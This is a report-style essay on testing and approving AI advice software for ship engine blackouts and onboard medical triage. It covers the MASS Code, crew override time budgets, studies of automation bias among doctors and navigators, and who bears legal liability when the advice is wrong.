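Neither method detects a sensor that is stuck at a believable value. A harder problem is that a failing engine also produces unusual readings, so software that withheld its advice whenever the readings looked unfamiliar could give no advice in the emergencies it was built for. The domain checks should therefore rely mainly on things the fault doesn't change, such as fuel type, seawater temperature and which sensors are fitted. If the readings themselves are unusual, the software can still warn the engineer, report that the cause is unknown, and show the raw values and the printed checklist.

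Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) has useful names for these situations. In a degraded state, the system has lost some ability but can continue without immediate risk. In a fall-back state, it has left its safe limits and the precautions have reduced the risk to a minimum. Advice software could be in a degraded state after losing one of several pressure sensors, and in a fall-back state when it shows only the checklist.

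The detector needs a separate test. A developer can leave all ships that sail in warm water out of the training data and then measure how often the detector flags their data as unfamiliar. This works less well for rare conditions. *The human element in data driven decision making for winter navigation*, by Musharraf and Liu, gives the example of sailing in ice, where data are scarce and the usual ways of validating a black-box model are insufficient.

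### What approvers ask for

The MASS Code probably excludes advice-only systems, but its approval process is a good outline for an owner who wants to test one properly. IMO divides it into five steps, which may overlap:

1. Preliminary design development, with a description of how the ship will operate and a first risk assessment.
2. Preliminary design approval, which includes a detailed plan for verification and validation.
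3. Testing, simulation and other checks.
4. Final approval.
5. Operation.

The plan in step 2 has to cover wrong and unexpected inputs, their order and timing, and how the system reacts to faults. Step 3 combines detailed simulation with tests of the components, their integration and the whole system. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before certification. For advice software, the participants would be the ship's engineers and medical officers.

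A ship can start operating during step 3 with a provisional certificate, which the flag administration limits to a stated period and area. The administration can issue it before the full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their tests and the administration has accepted any simulation results. Under the Code, there should also be extra protection during the trial. This arrangement is close to the limited use described above. A later software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability can require an additional survey.

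The Code's basic criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The applicant and the flag administration have to agree on what that means for each system, so two administrations could reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for the same software.

The EU considers the lack of an objective standard for AI in navigation and radio equipment a serious gap. Without one, certifying bodies have to refuse applications or approve them on inconsistent criteria, according to the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026). The proposed standards would not cover AI for machinery or medical advice.

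Classification societies have begun to fill the gap with guidance. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) is a recommended practice for building confidence that a system will behave as expected. A paper that DNV (2026) announced in March calls for assurance to continue throughout a system's life, with monitoring and fresh evidence as models, data and conditions change. It also recommends examining the whole system, including the people who use it. DNV has warned that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. The warning applies to software that keeps learning in service, so an owner can avoid much of the problem by installing a fixed version, although conditions on board will still change.

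The Bureau Veritas guidance covers data quality, risk assessment, model development and monitoring, but excludes language models and the integration of a model into a larger system. Both exclusions matter here because an assistant that reads manuals is a language model, and the failure on Royal Majesty arose from integration. IRClass, the Indian classification society, argues in *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (2026) that AI which becomes part of a ship's safety systems needs the same independent checks as other safety-critical equipment. It warns that success in low-stakes uses such as saving fuel could create too much confidence in riskier ones.

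### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DNV recommends linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that others can check the reasoning. For the blackout software, the main claim could be that engineers on a particular class of ships restore power at least as quickly and safely with the software as with the printed checklist alone. The case might then look like this:

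| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the blackouts these ships will have | Hazard analysis, accident reports, inspection of each ship | Crews run the machinery as the drawings show |
| The advice is correct and in time | All 432 combinations, searches, hardware tests | The simulator's timing matches the ship's |
| Engineers can use it | Trials with and without the software | Crews on board perform like those in the simulator |
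| The software recognises unfamiliar conditions | Tests on ships left out of training, with stuck sensors | Unfamiliar conditions show up in the available data |
| An update doesn't undo any of this | Repeated scenarios and replayed events | The tests include whatever the update broke |

The scenario list is the weakest part of the evidence, because nearly all the other evidence depends on it. A list based on the Dali's drawings would have left out the flushing-pump failure behind the second blackout, and the software could then have passed every simulation, hardware test and crew trial without anyone noticing the omission.

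The owner can reduce this risk by having an engineer trace the pipes and switches on each ship, and by asking departing chief engineers what they do differently from the manual. The owner can also measure the risk by checking the causes of real blackouts against the list. Suppose the fleet has 12 blackouts after the developer has finalized the list, and 3 of them have causes that aren't on it. The best estimate is that the list misses a quarter of blackouts, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Even a system that handled every listed fault flawlessly would then be untested on roughly one blackout in four.

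## How crews use the advice, and how they can override it

An engineer who disagrees with an advice screen doesn't need a button to override it, because he can simply do something else. But first he has to notice that the advice may be wrong, understand the situation well enough to judge it, and decide on an alternative. Then he has to act, and all four steps have to fit into the time he has left:

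notice + understand + decide + act < time available.

### Two time budgets

Suppose a ship loses power four minutes before it would hit a bridge pier, about as much time as the Dali had. To have a chance of turning clear, it needs main power back at least 90 seconds before impact, and even that is optimistic for a large ship. The advice appears 10 seconds after the blackout, so the engineer has 140 seconds to restore power. The screen recommends restarting generator 2, but that generator's fuel pump has stopped, so he should start the standby generator instead.

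On another ship, software advises at noon that a deckhand with belly pain can stay on board. He actually needs surgery, and a helicopter must reach the ship before it sails out of range at six. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Blackout | Belly pain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the advice may be wrong | 20 s: fuel pressure at generator 2 reads zero | 2 h: the next examination finds a higher fever |
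| Understand | 40 s: check the pump and the standby generator | 1 h: repeat the readings and reach a doctor |
| Decide | 15 s | 30 min: master and doctor agree on evacuation |
| Act | 45 s: start and connect the standby generator | 1 h 30 min: the helicopter flies out |
| Total | 120 s | 5 h |
| Time available | 140 s | 6 h |

The engineer has 20 seconds to spare on average, but if the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, about one attempt in four takes too long. To reduce that to one in twenty, the average would have to fall to about 90 seconds. If he tries generator 2 first and the failed start takes 50 seconds, he learns 30 seconds later than in the table that the advice was wrong, and he misses the limit by 10 seconds.

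Before acting, the engineer spends the most time on understanding, and a designer can shorten this step. If the screen shows the fuel pressure and pump state next to the recommendation, he may need 10 seconds instead of 40. Meanwhile, the officers on the bridge can prepare the anchor, which doesn't require a diagnosis.

In the medical case, noticing takes the longest, and how long depends on how often the officer examines the patient. If the software's answer reassures him and he waits until four o'clock, the total time rises to seven hours and the helicopter is an hour too late. Setting a fixed time for the next examination would protect this patient better than any on-screen feature.

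Crews can also rely too much on the software by assuming that all is well when it gives no warning. They then have no advice to reject and can notice a problem only through their own checks. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, took the absence of an alarm as a sign that the GPS signal was good.

### What people do with wrong advice

Researchers first described over-reliance in aviation and later documented it in medicine, where a recent randomised trial tested it with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' answers critically. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors,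 the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

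The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

Experience helps people reject wrong advice, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

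| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results of a randomised trial with pathologists look much more favourable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI assistance. In 477 of them, the pathologist went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and in only 32 from right to wrong. But that trial used a working AI model, while the researchers in the other two experiments chose how often the advice would be wrong.

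The same software can improve an officer's decisions overall and worsen them in emergencies. Suppose an officer makes the right decision in 60% of cases when working alone, 90% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. If the software is right in 90% of cases, his overall accuracy rises to 83%. The software would do more harm than good only if it were right in less than 57% of cases. Now suppose it is right in 95% of routine cases but only half of emergencies. His accuracy in emergencies then falls from 60% to 55%, although the average over all cases still looks good. Trials therefore have to report results for emergencies separately.

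### What navigators said, and what they did

In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (2022), Weber, Aylward and colleagues tested a system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed to avoid collisions. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, took part at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They worked three at a time in ship simulators, each steering a different ship in the same traffic. They had the system in some runs but not in others. Before each run, they wrote down what they planned to do.

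In the interviews, the navigators described the system as an adviser. One called it his "buddy" and another compared it to a co-pilot he didn't always listen to. Several warned against relying on it too much, and one insisted that the decision must be the navigator's.

The tracks show more influence than these remarks suggest. In 11 of the 29 runs that the researchers assessed, the ship probably followed the system's suggestion instead of the navigator's plan. They saw no influence in 16 runs, and 2 were unclear. In several of the 11, the plan was probably adjusted rather than replaced, since only 7 of the 58 runs made with or without the system departed from it altogether.

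Changing a plan to follow a suggestion isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the suggestion may have been better. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the study can't show how often navigators would have caught it. Some navigators misread correct output. Some thought a full 360-degree turn was an ordinary option because the screen didn't label it as an emergency manoeuvre. Others were confused when the system suggested a manoeuvre for a ship that had the right of way, although the manoeuvre was meant only as a last resort if the other ships failed to keep clear.

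The system also assumed that every other ship would hold its course and speed. In one scenario it suggested that one ship turn to port and an oncoming ship turn to starboard. If both had followed the advice, they could have ended up in a new crossing situation. Navigators can allow for this only if they know about the assumption.

First impressions also mattered. Navigators who disagreed with an early suggestion tended to dismiss the system, and some called it potentially dangerous. Those who agreed with it early were more tolerant of odd suggestions later. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment likewise created a good first impression. On a ship, several months of good advice about clogged filters could easily lead the crew to trust the software's advice about blackouts, even though it hasn't proved reliable there.

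In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed seafarers and collected 66 complete responses, about half from captains and officers of the watch. Another 100 people opened the survey but didn't finish it or gave unusable answers. The respondents looked at still images of two traffic situations and described what they would do. Then they saw a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" with a simple explanation.

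Most respondents disagreed with the statement that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant. This is very weak evidence that they would resist bad advice, because the assistant was always right and they had mostly read the situations correctly already, so they had little reason to change their plans.

Doctors also describe themselves as hard to sway. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one participant said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." The doctors in Pakistan were also free to ignore the AI's advice, and errors in it still lowered their scores. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't prove the German trainees wrong about themselves, but a seller shouldn't offer such statements as evidence that users will catch mistakes.

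Seafarers in both maritime studies also feared losing skills. One survey respondent expected that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves. Neither study measured whether skills declined. A shipping company could do so by timing crews in blackout drills before the software is installed, and again after a year of use with the software switched off. It would need similar ships without the software for comparison, because crews change and may improve with practice.

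### What the MASS Code requires

The MASS Code's clauses on human oversight are a useful checklist for advice-only software, even though IMO wrote them for autonomous and remotely operated ships. Under the Code's chapter on operational context, the people responsible for running the ship should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override the system if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility. The master should also have the means to intervene when necessary.

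Under the software chapter, the system should also give accurate, timely and unambiguous information and show the status of its tasks. The crew should be able to take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption. Under a separate clause of the Code on autonomous navigation, the means of override should be immediate, simple to operate and independent of the system it controls.

The navigation clause covers only the last of the four steps. In the blackout example, a perfect override would shorten the 45 seconds for acting but not the 75 seconds before that. The clauses on understanding and verifying are therefore more important for advice software, and also the hardest to test. "Ample time" is not defined as a number, but an owner could set one by drawing up a time budget for each emergency and timing crews in a simulator.

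Independent instruments are worth having even when the software only advises and doesn't control any equipment. An engineer can't check a recommendation against a fuel pressure reading if both come from the same failed computer. The engineer needs at least one gauge that works without the advice software and still has power in a blackout.

Under the Code, crew members should also always be able to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", and in an emergency alarm they should be able to control the ship until the emergency is over. So the crew may have to take over when they have the least time, possibly after months in which the system did the work. Onboard crew and remote operators should therefore train together for emergencies and system failures.

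### Four remedies

One remedy is to show how uncertain the software is about each answer, so that the crew can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the software marks 20 as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones. An officer who checks those 20 finds most of the errors, but he may then check the other 80 less carefully and miss the two errors among them. The uncertainty estimates can also be too confident, like the error bars in Louvros's flooding demonstration. This is more likely in unfamiliar conditions. A developer should at least test whether answers marked 90% certain are right about 90% of the time, including on ships that were not in the model's training data.

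The evidence on giving reasons for AI advice is mixed. A trade article, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4, some of it wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. For navigators, *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which more transparent systems improved awareness of the situation only in some respects or possibly only in some traffic.

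The difference probably arises because a radiologist can spot a false step in an argument about an X-ray but can't check the reasoning behind a coloured patch on an image. An officer with little medical training may not be able to spot the false step. The most useful reasons for a crew are therefore facts they can verify, such as "fuel pressure at generator 2 is zero". The reasons also have to be short, because at 200 words a minute a 60-word explanation takes 18 seconds to read, which is almost the engineer's whole margin.

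Asking for the user's own judgement first should help people notice a disagreement, and it gives an officer regular practice in forming his own view. Jirak, Maes and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that design features that force people to think can reduce over-reliance. However, the navigators at Chalmers wrote down a plan first and still often followed the system. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who used the AI outperformed those with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, so the order may matter less than expected. In the deckhand's case, a two-minute delay while the officer records his own findings does almost no harm, and the doctor ashore can use the record, but in the blackout even 30 seconds would be too long.

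Drills with the software off are the most direct way to keep crews able to work without it. Viking Sky's engineers, for example, had never practised for the kind of blackout they faced. But these drills can't teach crews to recognise bad advice, so crews also need drills in which the software is on and sometimes wrong. The trial in Pakistan suggests that classroom training won't be enough. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, however, so the results can't show how much the training helped.

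A company can combine these remedies, but should choose them according to how much time the crew would have to act. For a blackout, the screen should show facts the crew can verify, and the crew should drill often. When treating a patient, the officer also has time to make their own assessment and discuss what remains uncertain.

### Can an officer with a short medical course override a diagnosis?

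The main objection to relying on override is that it assumes a competent user. An officer who took a two-week course two years ago can't tell a good diagnosis from a plausible bad one, so his right to reject the AI's advice does little to protect the patient. That right may do more to protect the company, by making it easier to blame him afterwards.

The experiments support the objection. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct in only one in five cases. In a small simulation of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that doctors with more training were much less likely to be misled by wrong estimates. Both groups had far more medical training than a ship's officer. The Oxford trial also supports the objection, since members of the public did poorly with models that performed well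 alone.

An officer who is poor at judging the software's advice can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Suppose the software is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. The officer accepts 90% of its correct advice and rejects 20% of its wrong advice. A doctor ashore is right in 95% of the cases she sees.

| Rule on board | Right decisions in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 850 |
| The officer replaces advice he doubts with his own decision | At most 795 |
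| The officer sends advice he doubts to the doctor | About 874 |
| The doctor decides every case | 950 |

The ship does worse when the officer makes his own decisions than it would if he always followed the software. He wrongly rejects 85 correct recommendations and catches only 30 of the 150 wrong ones. He would have to catch more than 57% of the errors for his overrides to help overall.

Most of the benefit comes from the doctor seeing every case. The officer's doubts still help, but if he calls only when he has doubts, the doctor never sees the 120 wrong recommendations that the officer found convincing. A second opinion from ashore is therefore the best reply to the objection, provided that the officer calls the doctor regardless of what the software advises. The doctor should form a view from the officer's report and the original readings before seeing the software's answer, because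 wrong advice can mislead doctors too. The MASS Code similarly provides for procedures to get help from shore in an emergency.

This doesn't help when the link is down, so the crew also needs a safe default, an action agreed in advance that doesn't depend on the diagnosis. The default resembles the Code's fallback state, which the designer must show to be effective. For the deckhand, the default could be for an officer to examine him every two hours, keep trying to reach a doctor, and turn towards the nearest suitable port if nobody has answered by three o'clock.

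But no default is safe in every case. Diverting into a storm endangers the whole crew, and the nearest port may have no surgeon. The doctor and the company should therefore agree on the default for each voyage, and the master must remain free to override it. That decision depends on the weather, the distance and the ship, which the master is well qualified to judge.

A company can also limit the software to advising the officer to call a doctor, repeat a reading or treat the case as more urgent. The software would then never advise cancelling a call or lowering the urgency that the handbook gives, so a wrong recommendation would usually waste time or money rather than delay treatment. However, the officer may feel reassured when no urgent warning appears, so the screen should show when the next examination is due even if the software has found nothing alarming. A program that can only raise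 the urgency will also cause more unnecessary diversions, so a doctor should confirm any diversion while the link works.

The objection is weaker for machinery because a chief engineer can usually judge advice about a fuel pump. But the engineer may have only seconds to do it, so the same limits make sense. The software could recommend starting a standby generator without further checks, but show the supporting readings before it recommends stopping a running engine.

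## Who answers when the advice is wrong

Suppose that in March 2028 a 54-year-old cook on an EU-flagged cargo ship reports a burning chest and nausea at eight in the morning. The shipping company bought the ship's medical software in summer 2027. The second officer enters the symptoms and a pulse of 96. The software rates the case as probable indigestion and recommends an antacid and another check in six hours. The officer follows this advice, calls no doctor and tells the master that the cook has indigestion. The ship is within helicopter range until noon, but the master keeps his course. The cook dies at four in the afternoon, and a post-mortem finds a heart attack.

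National laws differ, but the family's possible claims would look roughly like this:

| Party | What it owed the cook | What his family would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The care of a competent officer with the same medical training | Such an officer would have called a doctor despite the software's answer |
| Master | A sound decision on course and evacuation | He had reason to doubt the diagnosis and did nothing about it |
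| Company | A trained crew, workable procedures and suitable equipment | A gap in these led the officer to rely on the software |
| Software maker | A product as safe as people are entitled to expect | The product was defective, even if nobody was careless |
| TMAS doctor | The care of a competent doctor working at a distance | The ship consulted her and she gave careless advice |
| Classification society | Careful surveys and audits | It owed the cook a duty and overlooked a gap it should have found |
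| Flag administration | Supervision of the ship and the company | The same, and that the law allows a claim against the state |

The family also has to link the mistake to the death. Suppose that, of 100 patients like the cook, 30 die if they stay on board and 20 die if a helicopter collects them in the morning. Evacuation would then have saved 10 of the 30 who died on board, so the chance that it would have saved this cook is one in three. If *m*₀ is the death rate on board and *m*₁ the death rate with evacuation, the chance is

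1 − *m*₁/*m*₀,

assuming that evacuation kills nobody who would have survived on board. An English court asks whether better care would more likely than not have saved the patient, so the family would succeed only if evacuation more than halved the risk. Under the US Jones Act, which covers seafarers who can sue their employer in the United States, the employer's negligence only has to have played some part in the death.

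### The master and the officer

Under SOLAS, neither the owner, the charterer, the company nor anyone else may stop a master from taking a decision that, in his professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea. The older wording, in the 2002 text *SOLAS V on Safety of Navigation*, protected decisions necessary for "safe navigation" and the marine environment. The present wording covers a diversion for a sick crew member much better.

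The International Safety Management (ISM) Code also requires the company to state that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" for safety decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 336/2006* (2006) makes the Code binding on EU-flagged ships that sail internationally, except fishing vessels, cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage and a few other types.

These rules protect a master who diverts, but they don't excuse one who should have diverted and didn't. A court would probably start with what the officer told the master. If the officer said only that the cook had indigestion, most masters would have accepted that. If the officer said that the cook had chest pain and that the software had classified it as indigestion, a careful master would have asked whether anyone had spoken to a doctor.

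The officer is more exposed because he saw the patient. His training should have taught him that chest pain can mean a heart attack and that a doctor is available at any hour. In his defence, he can say that the company gave him the software for this purpose and that he wasn't qualified to overrule it.

Masters don't always use their authority. Guidance from the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure shipowners against liability, acknowledges that some may hesitate for fear of repercussions. It suggests that managers ashore assure them of support in advance. Medical software could make the fear worse. If the master had diverted and the cook really had indigestion, the company's records would show an expensive diversion against the software's advice. A company could promise in writing never to hold a medical diversion against a master, whatever the software recommended.

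### The company

In most legal systems the company is liable for the negligence of its master and officers at work, so the family would normally sue the company rather than the officers or master. In some countries a workers' compensation scheme replaces such a claim. The Maritime Labour Convention also requires shipowners to have financial security for contractual claims when a seafarer dies from an occupational injury or illness. The family wouldn't have to prove fault to make a contractual claim, but the company could dispute whether a heart attack was occupational.

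To show that the company itself was at fault, the family's lawyer could use its duties under the ISM Code and ask for four kinds of record:

- The procedure for chest pain. The company has to have procedures for potential emergencies on board. It matters a great deal whether this one tells the officer to call a doctor immediately or to consult the software first.
- Training records. The company has to identify what training the crew needs and provide it, and give them information in a language they understand.
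- Earlier incidents. The crew has to report accidents and hazardous situations, and the company has to investigate them. A report from a sister ship that the software had missed a heart attack would be very damaging.
- Test records. The company has to identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous, and regularly test systems that are not in continuous use. This clearly fits a screen that goes blank. Whether it also fits software that runs normally and gives a wrong answer is open to argument.

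The Code also gives voluntary guidance some legal weight. Under the Code, as set out in the European Union's regulation, a company's safety management system should take into account applicable guidelines that IMO, flag administrations, classification societies and industry bodies recommend. A company that ignored its classification society's guidance on AI might have to explain why.

Fault could depend mainly on the written procedure. If the company instructed the officer to call a doctor only when the software rated a case as urgent, he followed instructions, and most of the fault moves to whoever wrote and approved the procedure. If the procedure required a call for every case of chest pain, the officer broke it. But if crews routinely skipped the call, the company would still have to explain why nobody noticed.

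### The software maker and product law

To sue the maker for negligence, the family would have to find out how the software was built and which engineer or manager was careless. Product liability avoids this, because the maker is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. The cook's software dates from 2027, so the directive applies if the maker also first sold it then. For a product sold before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive still applies, even if the accident happens years later. That directive doesn't mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software without a physical carrier.

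A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. That last factor helps the family, but one missed heart attack doesn't automatically prove a defect. If the software recognises 95% of heart attacks, the maker can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection and that officers do worse without it.

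The family might do better to criticise the questionnaire than the model. If it had no question about whether the cook was sweating or had pain in his arm, a heart specialist could explain to the court in a few minutes why that was unsafe. A warning to consult a doctor would help the maker's defence, but probably not much if it appeared in small print under a confident diagnosis, because the maker could foresee that a tired officer would skip it.

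The directive also makes the evidence easier to get. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect if any of these is true:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.

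If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind. Death after a missed heart attack qualifies. The maker can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that evacuation saves only one in three such patients. But the maker has to produce that evidence, so uncertainty about the figures hurts the family less.

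A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, that was within its control. It may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but EU countries can remove that defence in some cases.

More than one company may be liable. If the software passed the symptoms to another firm's language model and that model was defective, the family may be able to claim the full amount from either firm. If the maker is outside the European Union, its importer or EU representative is liable too. A shipping company that builds its own assistant could count as a manufacturer, since the EU's definition includes those who develop a product for their own use.

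The most important rule for the crew is that the maker's liability to the family isn't reduced when a defect and another person's mistake together cause the death. The maker therefore can't offer half the compensation on the grounds that the officer should have called a doctor, though it could try to recover money from the shipping company under national law. Compensation may fall if the cook himself was at fault, for example because he hid his chest pain for fear of losing his job. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to him.

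The directive covers death, injury and damage to some private property, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. If bad advice in a blackout ran the ship aground, an injured engineer could claim, but the owner couldn't recover the cost of repairing the hull. A claim under the directive also requires that the law of an EU country applies. If a Filipino cook made the claim, most EU courts would first ask whether the maker sold the product in the Philippines and, if not, where the shipping company acquired it.

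### When the software is a medical device

The family would have a much easier case if the maker had sold an unapproved medical device, because courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating an individual. The maker's instructions and advertising show this intention. Labelling a product "for information only" is therefore unlikely to exempt it if the maker advertises that it can identify heart attacks. Software that only stores messages or searches a handbook is generally not a medical device.

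The risk class depends on what could happen if the advice is wrong. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The cook's software is probably in one of the two higher classes. For all three classes, an outside body must review the product before sale, and the maker needs clinical evidence.

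US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a device, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal, such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health care professional.
- That professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

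The same program could therefore be exempt from device regulation when a TMAS doctor uses it but regulated when a ship's officer does. It would be hard to show that the officer can independently review a diagnosis of chest pain, even if he counts as a health care professional because he holds a medical training certificate. A program that reads an ECG is likely to be a device whoever uses it.

Both sets of rules depend on where the maker sells or supplies the product, so they may not cover a Liberian-flagged ship that buys its software in Singapore. They may not cover a general chatbot either, because its maker usually doesn't intend it for diagnosis. The chatbot could still be defective under EU product law if a court decided that its maker should have foreseen that use.

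### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Makers must manage risks, test accuracy, build in automatic logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A company using such a system must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would be difficult to show that the ship's officer meets this standard.

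Marine equipment is mostly exempt from these duties. For equipment under the Marine Equipment Directive, the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the technical rules. Software that gives engineers optional advice may not count as marine equipment, since that directive concerns equipment that international conventions require. The Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure includes road traffic, utilities and digital infrastructure, but not shipping.

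Medical software could still be high-risk in two ways. It could be a medical device that needs outside review, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to treat medical devices more like marine equipment. It could also fall under the Act's emergency category, which covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching help, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

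A program that a TMAS uses to rank incoming calls fits that category well. It is less clear whether the ship's tool does. The category's wording is not limited to hospitals, and the software's rating largely determined whether the cook got a helicopter. But the category is part of a list about access to essential services, and the officer was using the software to decide on treatment, not to allocate scarce ambulances. The wider reading, which would include the ship's tool, seems more likely to prevail because an error has the same consequence for the patient. No court has settled the question, since these duties don't apply yet.

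These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed categories and a year later for regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The cook's software, bought in summer 2027, would therefore probably be exempt in March 2028, even if the Act was meant to cover that kind of system.

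### The doctor, the classification society and the flag state

In this case the TMAS doctor owed the cook no duty, because nobody called her. Suppose the officer had sent her the software's summary, which read "stomach discomfort, no cardiac symptoms", although nobody had asked about cardiac symptoms. If she had agreed with the diagnosis, the family would have to show that a competent doctor in her position would have asked for more information.

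A court should judge the doctor by what she could do from a desk ashore, without examining the patient and perhaps over a poor connection. But chest discomfort in a man of 54 is a strong reason to ask about sweating, breathlessness and pain elsewhere, and to request an ECG if the ship has the equipment. The false summary could also support a claim against the software maker. If the doctor had recommended evacuation and the master had refused, the main question would be whether the master had a good reason, such as weather too rough for a helicopter.

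A classification society may have assessed the software itself, in which case the family would look at what it claimed to have checked. More often, it audits the company's safety management on behalf of the flag administration. A ship's safety management certificate lasts up to five years and needs only one check in between, while the company's document of compliance needs a check every year. That document is evidence that the company can comply with the ISM Code, but not that its medical software gives good advice.

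The best argument against an auditor would be that it read and passed a procedure telling officers to call a doctor only when the software advised it. Even then, courts have often been reluctant to find that a classification society owes a duty to people who didn't hire it, and the society may also claim the immunity of the state for which it acts. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice limited the immunity defence in a case against the Italian society RINA over a ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. The court held that ordinary classification and certification work doesn't normally give a society immunity, so the victims could sue RINA in Italy. It didn't decide whether RINA was at fault.

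If a court orders an EU flag state to pay for a death caused by a classification society's negligence, the state can recover money from the society. Their agreement can cap the amount, but EU law doesn't allow a cap below €4 million. The state itself is harder to sue, because many countries restrict claims over how officials supervise an industry. The state's most useful duty to the family may be to ensure that the death is adequately investigated. Amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention have required this for every seafarer's death on a flag state's ships since December 2024.

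### Blaming the nearest human

The officer has taken a short medical course and is using a questionnaire that leaves out some questions, and the system presents its wrong answer as certain. He is also the last person who could have called a doctor, so an accident report could easily describe the death as his mistake.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for its failures despite having had little control over what happened. She calls this a moral crumple zone because it protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She argues that public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors and paid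 too little attention to how the system had shaped what they could see and do.

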